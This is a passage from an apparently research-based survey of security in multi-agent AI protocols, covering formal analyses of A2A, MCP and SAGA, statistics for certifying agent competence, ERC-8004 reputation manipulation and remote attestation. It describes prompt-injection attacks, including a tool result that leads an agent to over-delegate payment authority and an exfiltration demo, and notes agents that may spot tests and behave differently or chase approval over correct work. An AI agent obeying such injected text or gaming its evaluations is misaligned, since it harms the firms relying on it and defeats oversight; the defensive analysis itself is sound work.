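$$\forall t:\ \mathrm{client}(t) \in \{\mathrm{owner}(\mathrm{ctx}(t))\} \cup \mathrm{shared}(\mathrm{ctx}(t))$$

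The attacker must still obtain a valid ID, which is hard if IDs are long and random but easier if they appear in logs.

**Loss of identity across hops.** A2A authenticates each hop separately. When C pauses for authorisation, the request that reaches the firm therefore seems to come from A, and nothing in A2A identifies C or shows how many agents are between A and C. The service that issues the credential lacks this information too. If the credential passes through a dishonest B, B can keep a copy and use it later for something else. The specification advises binding credentials to the agent that needs them, but this doesn't solve the problem because, as Lotfi and colleagues point out, the firm can't reliably identify that agent.

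They would require every authorisation pause to carry a signed record of the original principal and the chain so far. The issuer would then make the credential valid only for the named recipient and only with that recipient's key. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), a later series of experiments on multi-hop delegation, also concludes that stronger A2A designs need delegation with a verifiable origin and explicit attenuation.

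**Unattested skills.** Even with a signed card, an agent that follows the protocol can advertise customs expertise it doesn't have, receive a firm's confidential papers and return an invented declaration without triggering an error. The proposed fix is for a third party that the client already trusts to sign a statement linking the skill to the agent, its key and a period of validity. Clients would have to check this statement before delegating sensitive tasks, and an attested agent could still do the work badly.

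Lotfi and colleagues built machine-checked models of all three flaws, using Alloy for contexts and skills and TLA+ for identity across hops. Each model included A2A's existing protections and still produced an attack. When they added the missing rule to each model, the attack disappeared. They have not yet checked their repairs for the other eight flaws, or whether existing software could adopt any of the repairs without breaking.

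They did not use ProVerif, on the grounds that its network attacker falls outside their threat model. This reasoning seems hasty, since a network attacker with a valid account can do anything a compliant agent can. A better reason is that two of the three flaws concern the data a server stores or the claims in a description, which are more natural to express in Alloy than in a language for encrypted messages.

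### The maintainers' answer on contexts

The A2A project had discussed context injection before A2ABreak appeared. In March 2026 a developer, amit-raut, proposed a change to the project's Python library in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*. It would have let a server record the first caller of each context and refuse others, but this check would have been off by default.

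A reviewer, mikeas1, replied that the protocol doesn't require a context to belong to one user and leaves its authorisation model "entirely up to the agent developer". In April ishymko, a member of the project, added that version 1.0 of the library tracks who owns a task but not who owns a context, because it never uses a context ID to store or fetch anything. It passes the ID and the caller's identity to the developer's code, which can check ownership. The project did correct some of its published examples, which had handled contexts badly.

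This exchange exposes a weak point in A2ABreak's method. Lotfi and colleagues count a missing protection as a flaw unless the specification deliberately excludes it, and they don't accept a vague reference to developers as an exclusion. The maintainers say they deliberately left this choice to developers. Their case is reasonable because two departments of one company may want to share a context. But A can't see which choice B's provider made, and Lotfi and colleagues' rule would also permit sharing if the owner agreed.

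Lotfi and colleagues reported to the project the two findings they considered most severe, context injection and the loss of identity. They write that the project's steering committee has responded and is working with them on changes to the specification.

### Five protocols, alone and in pairs

Many agents use more than one protocol, and two protocols can be unsafe together even if each is sound by itself. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) studies this problem with a system called AgentThread. It covers A2A, MCP, the Agent Network Protocol, IBM's former Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents.

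AgentThread turns the rules in each specification into structured records and the records into TLA+ models. TLC then checks each model against up to 11 security properties. When it finds an attack, the researchers try to repeat the same steps on real software. The 55 combinations of protocol and property came out as follows:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Failure in both the specification and the software | 12 |
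| Failure in the specification only | 23 |
| Pass | 10 |
| Not applicable or not checked | 10 |

Not all of the 35 failures violate a requirement. Zheng and colleagues separate violations of a MUST from cases where a specification only recommends a protection or never mentions it. A2A's failures on delegation, consent, audit records and the withdrawal of credentials all involve protections that its specification does not require. For example, it does not require developers to stop an agent from delegating more authority than it received. That is a serious gap for the firm, but developers who follow the specification have done nothing wrong.

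The clearest violation concerns MCP, whose specification requires servers to sanitise what their tools return. Zheng and colleagues sent five injected instructions through the official library, and all five came out unchanged. The library is not clearly at fault, because the rule is addressed to the people who run servers, and nobody has a reliable way to remove every malicious instruction from ordinary text.

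A2A passes AgentThread's test of "capability attestation", but Lotfi and colleagues list unattested skills among its flaws. The two results probably concern different properties. *AgentRFC* defines attestation as cryptographically tying a list of skills to the agent that declares it, which a signed card can do. Lotfi and colleagues ask whether the agent actually has the skills it declares.

The software evidence consists of 80 tests, 13 of them on A2A. Some tests ran an attack, while others only inspected the code to confirm that it had no place for a missing check. The A2A tests used version 0.3.25 of the Python library, so they don't show how the 1.0 library behaves.

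*AgentRFC*, from March 2026, appears to be an earlier version of the same study. Both papers have the same first two authors, cover the same five protocols, use the same grid of 11 properties and extract 37 rules from MCP. The earlier paper reports 33 failures and 42 tests, and the later one reports 35 failures and 80 tests. Neither paper mentions the relationship. Adding their totals would almost certainly count many results twice.

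### From a tool result to wider authority

Zheng and colleagues also built eight models, each joining two protocols or two systems that use the same protocol. They checked 43 security obligations in these models and found counterexamples to 30. The earlier study, *AgentRFC*, reported counterexamples to 20 of 21. The later study added three pairs and 12 checks on whether the software connecting the protocols stays within its own permissions, so the lower rate does not mean that the protocols improved.

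The connecting software is the bridge. In the shipment, B uses MCP to look up tariffs and A2A to hire C, so the program that takes results from one and uses them in the other is a bridge. One of the counterexamples joins exactly these two protocols. With the shipment's details filled in, it runs like this:

| Step | What happens | Why it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An MCP tool returns a tariff page with a hidden instruction to let C pay any account | The library passes the text on unchanged |
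| 2 | The bridge adds the page to the material from which B's model writes its A2A tasks | Neither specification covers this software |
| 3 | B's model obeys and gives C more authority than the original grant allowed | A2A doesn't limit what an agent may delegate |
| 4 | An investigator finds no complete record of what happened | The bridge lies outside both protocols' logs |

Each message is valid by itself. MCP delivered a tool result and A2A delivered a task, so checking either protocol alone would miss the connection between them. If the firm's bank verified the whole chain of signed links, it would refuse a payment they didn't cover and the attack would fail, but this check is not part of A2A.

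This counterexample exists only in the model. Zheng and colleagues ran software tests on two chained MCP servers and on MCP joined with the Agent Client Protocol, but they had no production bridge between MCP and A2A to test. They cite a similar attack that worked with MCP alone. In a demonstration by the security company Snyk, an agent fetched a web page through one MCP server, obeyed an instruction hidden in it, read a local file through a second server, and sent the contents out through the first.

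### Who is responsible for the bridge

For four of the protocols, Zheng and colleagues also recorded who is supposed to provide each protection and whether the software does so. They found 32 gaps among 35 records. In 18 of these gaps, the specification makes somebody responsible for the protection, but the library has no mechanism to provide it. The identity check in the Agent Network Protocol was the only protection against attack that had both a responsible party and working enforcement.

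No protocol assigns responsibility for the bridge. MCP's developers can say that delegation is A2A's concern, and A2A's developers can say that tool results are MCP's. Someone who discovers the attack in the table would have trouble finding anyone to report it to, because fixing either protocol's library would not change the bridge.

B's provider is still responsible in a wider sense, because it chose to join the two protocols and runs the software that does it. A contract with the firm could make it liable for the result. But under opaque execution, A can't see whether B's provider has secured the bridge, or even that B has one. A specification could at least give providers the requirements for a secure bridge. Zheng and colleagues propose that each bridge have a contract listing the data, credentials and tools it may use, and they built such contracts into their models.

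### What researchers have proved about SAGA

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture for controlling which agents may contact each other, and it includes proofs as well as tests. The architecture puts a central registry, called the Provider, between the agents. This registry is a separate service from the companies that run the agents. A person has to pass an identity check before registering any agent, and then writes a contact policy for it. For example, the policy might let any agent from a particular firm's domain open contact up to ten times.

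When A wants to contact B, it asks the registry, which checks B's policy and returns one of B's one-time public keys. A and B then each compute the same secret key $K$ without sending it:

$$K = \mathrm{KDF}\big(\mathrm{DH}(sk_A, pk_B^{\text{once}})\big) = \mathrm{KDF}\big(\mathrm{DH}(sk_B^{\text{once}}, pk_A)\big)$$

DH (Diffie-Hellman) combines one party's private key with the other's public key, and KDF turns the result into the encryption key $K$. B uses $K$ to encrypt a token that contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and A's public key. A attaches this token to its requests. If another agent steals the token and uses it, B rejects the requests because the key in the token doesn't match the caller's.

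Syros and colleagues modelled SAGA in ProVerif and in Verifpal, a similar tool with a simpler language. They proved that agents are authenticated when they register and when they communicate with each other, and that their messages to each other stay secret. These proofs assume an attacker who can intercept and construct any message but can't break the cryptography. They explicitly exclude prompt injection. If the packing list contains an instruction to reveal the firm's data and B follows it, SAGA still securely delivers the reply containing that data.

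The first version of the *SAGA* paper (2025) also describes tests of eight attacks. The system rejected seven, including ones that used expired tokens or false identities. It accepted the eighth, in which a malicious agent held a valid token. The remaining protections in that case are the token's limits and the owner's ability to block the agent afterwards. The protocol added about 0.165 seconds to tasks that took from 28 seconds to six minutes.

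All of this assumes that the registry is honest. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom helped design SAGA, dropped that assumption in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. A compromised registry can admit users without checking their identity, so their agents can't be traced to a person. It can issue more one-time keys than a policy permits. It can also report that it has blocked an agent when it hasn't. Running several copies of the registry in the way SAGA originally suggested doesn't prevent this, because that method can handle machines that crash but not machines that give false responses.

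Laws and colleagues offer several defences. The strongest requires a group of registry servers to agree on every operation, so a dishonest minority can't change the outcome, but it handles the most common requests at only about 1% of plain SAGA's rate. Monitoring the registry's logs keeps roughly 95% of the original speed, and having selected agents send the registry test requests keeps about 85%. These two faster methods detect most kinds of misconduct instead of preventing them, so an unauthorised agent may already have made contact by the time anyone notices. A mixed version uses server agreement only for the most sensitive agents.

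The proofs about SAGA are still correct. They just don't cover this adversary, as the 1989 derivation didn't cover D.

### OAuth and newer designs for delegation

A2A agents often log in with OAuth, which has been formally analysed more thoroughly than A2A itself. In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz (2016) modelled the protocol and much of the web around it, including browsers, scripts and domain names. They found previously unknown attacks, proposed fixes and proved the fixed protocol secure.

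One of the attacks resembles Lowe's. A client that works with several login servers can mix them up and send a credential from an honest server to a dishonest one. The repair is also similar, in that the login server adds its name to its reply. The proof assumes that developers apply the repairs and follow the recommended practices. It covers how a client obtains access, but not what happens when the client is an agent that passes its task to another company.

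Some new delegation protocols now come with proofs from the start. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes Chen's AITH protocol, which withdraws an agent's authority within one second and has five security theorems checked in Tamarin against a Dolev-Yao attacker.

*SUDP* (2026), which presents a protocol for letting agents use secrets on someone's behalf, proves that anyone who could break the protocol could also break one of its components, for example by forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash. An attacker's chance of success is therefore tiny as long as each component is sound. This proof covers the cryptography more fully than a Tamarin proof, which assumes the cryptography is perfect, but the model includes only one holder of secrets and one protected state.

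None of these results applies to A2A in its current form, but they show that designers can prove useful properties of delegation, including its secrecy and the origin of a request, if they build the necessary signatures and names into the protocol.

### Small models, real code and the meaning of messages

A model checker that finds an attack proves that the attack works in its model, because it gives steps anyone can follow. Finding no attack is much weaker evidence that none exists. In AgentThread, TLC examined A2A with four agents, three permissions, eight messages and at most 12 operations, so it would miss an attack that needs a thirteenth operation. The same caution applies to Lotfi and colleagues' repaired models, since searching a small system doesn't prove that a repair works in a chain of any length.

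Lowe checked the repaired Needham-Schroeder protocol in a small system, then proved by hand that if the small system is secure, a system of any size is too. Nobody has published a comparable theorem for A2A.

The model may also describe a slightly different protocol from the one in use. *AgentRFC* examined what it calls the Agent Negotiation Protocol and rated it the least mature of the five. The later paper instead includes the Agent Network Protocol and credits it with the strongest built-in security mechanisms. The first study may be based on a misreading of the protocol or on a different document. In either case, TLC would have checked the resulting model without detecting the discrepancy.

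A mistake in a model can make a proof trivial. If the mistake prevents the agents in a Tamarin model from completing a run, "every order that C accepts came from B" is true only because C never accepts an order. Xiao and colleagues, whose system uses language models to write Tamarin models, guard against this by having Tamarin confirm after each new rule that an honest run can still finish. Such checks will matter more as language models take over more of this work, because fewer people will have read each model line by line.

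Real software can be better or worse than its model. One of the failures that AgentThread found in MCP's specification did not occur in the software, because the underlying web connection supplied the missing check. SAGA's design gets certificates from an outside authority, but its 2025 prototype ran that authority as part of the registry, so an intruder who took over the registry could also have issued false certificates.

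*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates what a proof checker has confirmed from the assumptions needed to apply those results to a running system. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) checks a model of agents' permissions in the proof language Lean and makes the same distinction. Its list of what Lean does not prove includes the cryptographic code, recovery from crashes, the agent's intent, and whether the approval service records permissions correctly.

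The largest simplification is that a symbolic model treats a message's content, such as the packing list, as a single symbol. Tamarin can prove that nobody altered the list between the exporter and B, but the proof holds even if the exporter hid an instruction in it. AgentThread goes further by letting a tool result switch the model's state from clean to compromised. TLC can then work out what could happen if B's language model obeys the instruction, but not how likely it is to obey.

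In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) rate the likelihood and impact of twelve risks in A2A and three other protocols, but their ratings are qualitative. Measuring how often B obeys a poisoned packing list requires giving it many such lists and counting. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran this kind of test with simulated office and banking tasks. A rate measured this way applies only to the model and attacks tested.

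## Competence: skill claims, reputation and financial stakes

Counting an agent's mistakes on many poisoned packing lists measures how well it resists attack. The same method can measure how good B is at customs work, which neither its key nor its token can establish. Before A hires B, the evidence of B's skill includes the claim on its Agent Card. It may also include test results signed by a customs association that tested B, ratings published by earlier clients, and a deposit that B's provider loses if B gets a declaration wrong.

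An agent's card is the weakest evidence of competence, because the provider loses nothing by making a false claim. Hu and Rong point out that a false claim may not be a lie, since a language model can hallucinate competence. They would use such claims only to choose candidates for closer vetting. A third party's signed statement is better evidence, partly because a prompt injection can't produce one without the issuer's key. Lotfi and colleagues proposed such statements to fix A2A's unattested skills. The value of a statement depends on what the issuer did to check the skill before signing.

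### What 300 clean declarations show

Suppose the association gives B 300 past shipments, and a licensed broker finds no mistake in any of the declarations. If B's true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run of $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

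For 300 trials the bound is 0.99%, so the result supports a failure rate below 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about one time in twenty. This is slightly different from a 95% probability that B's failure rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how good B seemed before the test.

A single mistake raises the bound to about 1.6%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing software agents in simulations, calculates how many more trials are needed to compensate for failures. To certify a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, a tester needs 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two.

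The more serious an error would be, the lower the bound should be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts from even odds that a system is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe one is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. In its model, the regulator needs 915 clean tests if the harm would occur once in a hundred uses, but 92,097 if it would occur once in ten thousand. A wrong tariff code on a box of chairs doesn't call for that much testing, but a wrong declaration that puts undeclared lithium batteries on an aircraft might.

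The association also has to publish every test it runs. An agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, so if its provider pays for twenty separate runs, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have no failures. A client who sees only that run will be misled, even though its results are accurate.

### When the bound lapses

The bound applies only to the version of B that took the test, so it lapses when the provider replaces the model. Repeating the test after each update is expensive, and A can't rely on its own experience instead. If A sends B 20 shipments a month and the provider updates the model every month, A never sees more than 20 declarations from the same version. Even if all 20 are clean, A can conclude only that B's error rate is below 14%.

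The trials also have to resemble the work. Suppose only six of the 300 test shipments contained lithium batteries. B got all six right, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The overall figure of 1% is correct only for the mixture of goods in the test, so it is nearly useless to a firm that ships only batteries.

A third problem arises if B or its provider can detect the test. The provider might recognise the association's account and send its shipments to a better model or a human broker. B's model might detect that the shipments are old and handle them differently. Either way, the test would not measure how B performs for ordinary customers. The association can reduce this risk by sending its trials through ordinary customers' accounts, mixed with real work.

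The formula also needs independent trials. Running B 300 times on one packing list shows only that B can handle that list. Published results often leave it unclear whether the trials were independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had reported. One of OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. When a developer reports 0% without the number of trials, there may still have been failures, because the figure may have been rounded.

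*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical certificates for agents with dangerous capabilities, similarly warns that its certificates depend on assumptions about how test results carry over to other conditions, and that audits do not test those assumptions. A useful attestation for B would therefore state the model version, the dates, the kinds of goods, how the association chose the shipments, what counted as a mistake, and how many B made. If a badge only reads "certified for customs", A cannot tell whether the test covered anything like its own shipment.

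### Five hops at 95%

If five agents work on a task in turn and each gets its part right 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 77% of the time:

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

This calculation assumes that one mistake anywhere ruins the result, that mistakes are independent, and that nobody corrects them.

Even if the agents' mistakes aren't independent, the chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 25%, so the chain succeeds at least 75% of the time. If all five agents fail on exactly the same shipments, the chain succeeds 95% of the time. Agents built on the same model may be closer to this case, because they may all misread the same label. Shared mistakes raise the chain's success rate above 77%, but they also make a second opinion less useful. Two agents that are each right 95% of the time are both wrong on one shipment in 400 if their mistakes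 are independent, but on one in 20 if they always fail on the same shipments.

Catching and fixing four out of five mistakes at each hop lowers the error rate to 1% per hop, and the chain then succeeds 95% of the time. This is one reason to check individual results even when every agent has a good record.

Without such checks, each agent has to be right about 99% of the time for all five together to reach 95%. With 300 clean trials per agent, the association could be 95% confident in each agent separately, but it would be guaranteed only 75% confidence in all five together. To be 95% confident in all five, it needs 99% confidence in each, which takes 459 clean trials per agent, or 2,295 in total. Under opaque execution, A may not know that there are five agents, in which case it can't do the multiplication.

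### Records of past work

Few providers will pay for 459 supervised trials, but a popular customs agent may clear thousands of real shipments. Reputation systems try to use that experience. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, a private threshold that each client sets. A client might give a newcomer small payments under close supervision, then raise the payments and supervise it less as its record grows.

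Ratings can mislead even if every reviewer is honest. An agent can build a perfect record by accepting only easy jobs, as Tomašev and colleagues note. A single score also mixes different kinds of work, which *AgentReputation* (2026) calls dangerous. The paper also warns that agents may learn to win approval instead of doing the job well. Customs work is especially vulnerable because a client usually rates B when the goods arrive, while an audit that finds the wrong tariff code may come years later. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) adds that services change, so scores have to be updated with new evidence.

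A dishonest operator with many identities can use them to praise its own agent or criticise a competitor, which is known as a Sybil attack. Operators can also abandon a badly rated name, do small jobs well for months and then steal from one large client, or buy a name with a good reputation. In a draft Ethereum standard, agents vouch for each other through chains of endorsements. The draft acknowledges that whoever acquires a name inherits the trust placed in it, and recommends that endorsements for high-stakes work expire within 90 days.

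### The ERC-8004 registries

The largest public experiment with agent reputation uses ERC-8004, a proposed standard for blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It describes three registries: agents' identities, clients' feedback and independent checks of agents' work. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* states that the protocol can't guarantee that advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The registries for feedback and independent checks are supposed to provide evidence of both.

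*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines what people have put in the registries. It covers every identity and feedback event on three blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May. It also draws on payment records and the files that agents and reviewers linked to.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
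| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the 173,473 registrations are therefore placeholders. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain have a valid file, but 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that chain, share one description, of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent". Registrations have continued to grow. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 on blockchain-based AI markets by October, but this figure doesn't show how many of the agents work.

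To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced which account first sent money to each reviewer's account, and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. A shared source suggests coordination but does not prove it, since unrelated people who withdraw money from the same exchange could also share one. The reviewers' behaviour makes coordination more plausible. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all feedback on that chain. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of these accounts made no further transactions.

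Among agents that still had some feedback after the flagged reviews were removed, those reviews had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about nine on BNB Smart Chain. But on BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing them more often left agents with no rating.

Almost anyone can leave feedback, which is part of the problem. An earlier version of the standard limited scores to a range of 0 to 100 and required the agent's signed permission for each reviewer. The deployed contracts have neither rule. They only stop an agent's owner or authorised operators from rating it, and an owner can get around this with a new account. Requiring permission would also have had a drawback, because a bad agent could refuse it to unhappy clients.

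The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, which makes matters worse. To move an agent with $n$ ratings and an average of $m$ to any target $\tau$, an attacker needs one rating of

$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Even if scores were capped at 100, one more rating of 100 would lift the median agent on each chain past 90. That rating costs about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base.

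The standard warns against unfiltered averages and relies on other companies to build scoring systems that select credible reviewers. The researchers say these systems do not exist yet. They recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence, and accepting feedback only with evidence of a real transaction. At least 98.7% of records on every chain had no such evidence. The few records on Base that claimed a payment were flagged just as often as the rest, because nobody verifies the claim. Verification would help, but an operator could still pay its own agent and get most of the money back.

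The third registry, for independent checks, would be the most useful for judging competence. The researchers found no working deployment of it, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) leaves the registry out because it contained almost nothing.

### Limiting what fake identities can take

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to make fake identities useless for increasing the amount an attacker can steal. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, in money, to agents it knows. A client can pay a stranger only through a path of such links with enough unused trust on each one. Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 euros of trust to an attacker. The attacker can create 10,000 identities that trust each other without limit, but every payment from an honest client still has to cross one of those two links. At any time, the most that honest agents can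 lose is

$$F \le C(\text{honest} \to \text{dishonest})$$

where $C$ is the total trust that honest agents have extended to dishonest ones, here 20 euros.

A payment reserves trust along its path. If the client is satisfied, the system releases the reservation and adds a direct link from the client to the seller, worth the amount paid. If not, the reserved trust is permanently lost. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 identities, losses stayed within the bound. Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents.

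The proof assumes that the agents that seed the network with trust are honest. The bound can also grow, because clients extend more trust when they are satisfied, even if they have missed a mistake such as a wrong tariff code. The bound covers only the money paid to dishonest agents. If the firm pays B 60 euros for a bad declaration and customs fines the firm 5,000 euros, AgentValve limits only the loss of the 60 euros.

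### Deposits

A deposit can make cheating unprofitable even for an agent with no record. Suppose B can gain $g$ by cheating, someone detects this with probability $d$, and B then loses its deposit $S$. Cheating brings B an expected $g - dS$ more than honest work does, so the deposit deters it if

$$dS > g, \quad\text{or}\quad S > \frac{g}{d}$$

B might save 100 euros by guessing the tariff code instead of paying a specialist to check it. The deposit B needs depends heavily on how often someone would notice:

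| Way of cheating | Gain | Chance of detection | Deposit must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the code, with frequent inspections | €100 | 20% | €500 |
| Guess the code, with rare inspections | €100 | 5% | €2,000 |
| Sell the firm's customer list | €10,000 | 1% | €1,000,000 |

If nobody can detect the cheating, no deposit is large enough.

Mistaken accusations raise the deposit required. If an honest B loses its deposit with probability $f$, the condition becomes $(d-f)S > g$. With inspections that catch 20% of cheats and wrongly condemn 5% of honest jobs, the deposit has to exceed 667 euros instead of 500. An honest B would also lose an average of about 33 euros per job, which it would presumably add to its price. If the judge cannot distinguish cheats from honest agents, $d$ equals $f$ and a deposit does not deter cheating. In a forum discussion of the standard, also titled *ERC-8004*,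 a contributor argues more generally that a deposit without a way to verify work or settle disputes gives too little security for most applications.

Another contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread lists several ways to decide when to release money held for a job. A group could vote on the result, or a third party that both sides trust could repeat the work. The agent could prove that it ran the job in protected hardware. Or the money could go to the agent automatically unless the client objects in time. For customs declarations, automatic release is convenient but weak, because the period for objections would probably end long before an audit. Keeping the deposit locked until the audit would tie up the provider's money for years.

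The formula also assumes a separate deposit for each job. If fifty clients rely on the same 500 euros, B can cheat all of them, gain 5,000 and lose 500. Another assumption is that B's provider wants to make money. Hu and Rong note that a deposit won't stop a purely malicious attacker who is willing to lose it. They also point out that large deposits favour rich providers, so a small but excellent customs specialist may be unable to compete.

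Deposits do give A some indirect evidence of competence. Suppose B would make a profit of 30 euros on the job but would lose a 500-euro deposit if someone noticed a mistake, and there is a 20% chance that someone notices a mistake. If B gets 1% of declarations wrong, it expects to lose one euro from its deposit and should take the job. If it gets 40% wrong, it expects to lose 40 euros and should refuse. This works only if the provider has a realistic idea of B's failure rate, so an overconfident provider may still offer the deposit.

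### Scores that anyone can recompute

Whoever calculates a reputation score could quietly favour some agents. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes to prevent this by publishing the data and the formula so that anyone can repeat the calculation. Kroehl works for MolTrust, which runs a registry of agents.

The proposal applies this idea to a yes-or-no test of whether a registry has broad, independent support. MolTrust would put a fingerprint of the relevant data on several blockchains. Anyone could then download the data, check that it matches the fingerprint, and see whether five conditions hold:

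1. At least 31 days have passed since the rules were fixed, with no valid veto.
2. At least 101 organisations that pass a filter for fake identities rely on the registry.
3. They belong to at least four independent clusters.
4. No organisation has more than 10% of the voting weight.
5. No cluster has more than 33%.

The test treats organisations as one cluster if the same parties endorse them, whatever they say about themselves. This makes it harder for an operator to pass off a hundred fake organisations as independent. However, the threshold for overlap is public, so a careful operator could vary the endorsements enough to stay below it.

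If a recomputed answer matches the published one, the registry applied its stated rules to the data it published, without a secret exception for a favoured customer. But the match doesn't show that the data are complete or true, or that the rules measure anything A cares about. ERC-8004's averages, for example, are already easy to recompute. If one owner uses 80 accounts to give B scores of 100, everyone who recomputes the average will get 100.

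None of the five conditions concerns how well an agent does its job. MolTrust has a separate trust score for that, based on signed records of agents' interactions, but MolTrust's own registry computes it. The five-condition test also uses trust scores to decide which organisations count. The test isn't in full operation yet. Kroehl reports that it can run on a test network, that the registry contains only dozens of agents, and that its defences against fake identities are untested under attack.

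## Execution: proving what ran and checking the result

Ratings and test results describe B's earlier work. When B returns a new customs declaration, A may also need evidence that B ran the program and model its provider advertises, and that this declaration is correct. Proving one doesn't prove the other, since a cheaper substitute model can pick the correct tariff code and the advertised model can pick the wrong one.

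Evidence of what ran still helps A judge the declaration, because it can show whether the version of B that prepared it is the version that was tested. The customs association's 300 clean declarations count only for the tested version.

### Remote attestation

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines in this way, and some of the graphics processors that run language models have a similar mode. Remote attestation lets A check from a distance what such hardware is running. Tomašev and colleagues recommend doing this before handing over sensitive data. It takes five steps:

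1. Measurement. When B's virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash $m$ of its initial contents.
2. Challenge. A sends B a fresh random number $n$.
3. Quote. The hardware signs a short report that contains $m$ and a hash of $n$ together with $pk$, the public key of B's end of the connection.
4. Comparison. A verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificates and compares $m$ with a reference value $m^*$, the hash of the program it expects.
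5. Binding. A confirms that the report contains the number it sent and the key it is actually connected to.

If $sk$ is a signing key that only the hardware holds, the quote is

$$q = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(m,\ H(n \,\Vert\, pk)\big)$$

Without the fresh number, B's provider could run the approved program once, save the quote and send it to every later customer. Without the connection's key, the provider could forward A's challenge to an honest machine, return that machine's quote, and process the shipment elsewhere.

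The last step, binding the quote to the connection, is harder than it looks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of doing this. None of them prevented relay attacks, in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The weakness affects products in use, including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp. A quote identifies a program, not the machine or company running it, so A still needs the identity checks described earlier.

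A also has to know what $m$ covers. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that on TDX it records the virtual machine's initial state. B would probably load a large model's weights after starting up, because they take up many gigabytes. Unless the measured program hashes the weights and rejects any but the expected ones, $m$ shows which program loaded a model but not which model it loaded. $m$ also doesn't cover the packing list, which arrives even later.

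### When the code and weights are secret

If B's code and weights were public, anyone could build the program, hash it and obtain $m^*$. The build would have to produce the same bits on every computer, which takes some care but is possible. But B's provider probably regards the code and weights as trade secrets, so anyone checking B has to get the reference value from someone else.

The provider can publish the expected hash. A match then shows that the machine runs the program the provider hashed, but that could be any program. Google's Private AI Compute, a service for processing users' data on protected servers, seems to have a version of this problem. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes Google's technical brief as saying that attestations are compared with "internal reference values", which outsiders have to take on trust. Publishing the hash does make it harder to change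 the program unnoticed, because a new program has a new hash.

An auditor could instead read the code under a confidentiality agreement and sign $m^*$. Anyone relying on that signature must then trust the auditor as well as the hardware manufacturer.

A test can also replace reading the code. The customs association could record B's measurement during the 300 test shipments, then sign a statement that the program with this hash made no mistakes. A would compare that hash with the one in today's quote. This would tie the test to the version now running without revealing how B works. But even correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash, so after every update the provider would need a new test or someone to vouch that the change was harmless.

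### Attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that nobody can extract the hardware's signing key or alter a measurement. Researchers have shown otherwise several times since 2025. In October 2025, a group from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, a device that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They built it for less than \$1,000 and used it to extract attestation keys from fully updated machines. An attacker with such a key can sign a quote for any program on any computer until the manufacturer revokes the key.

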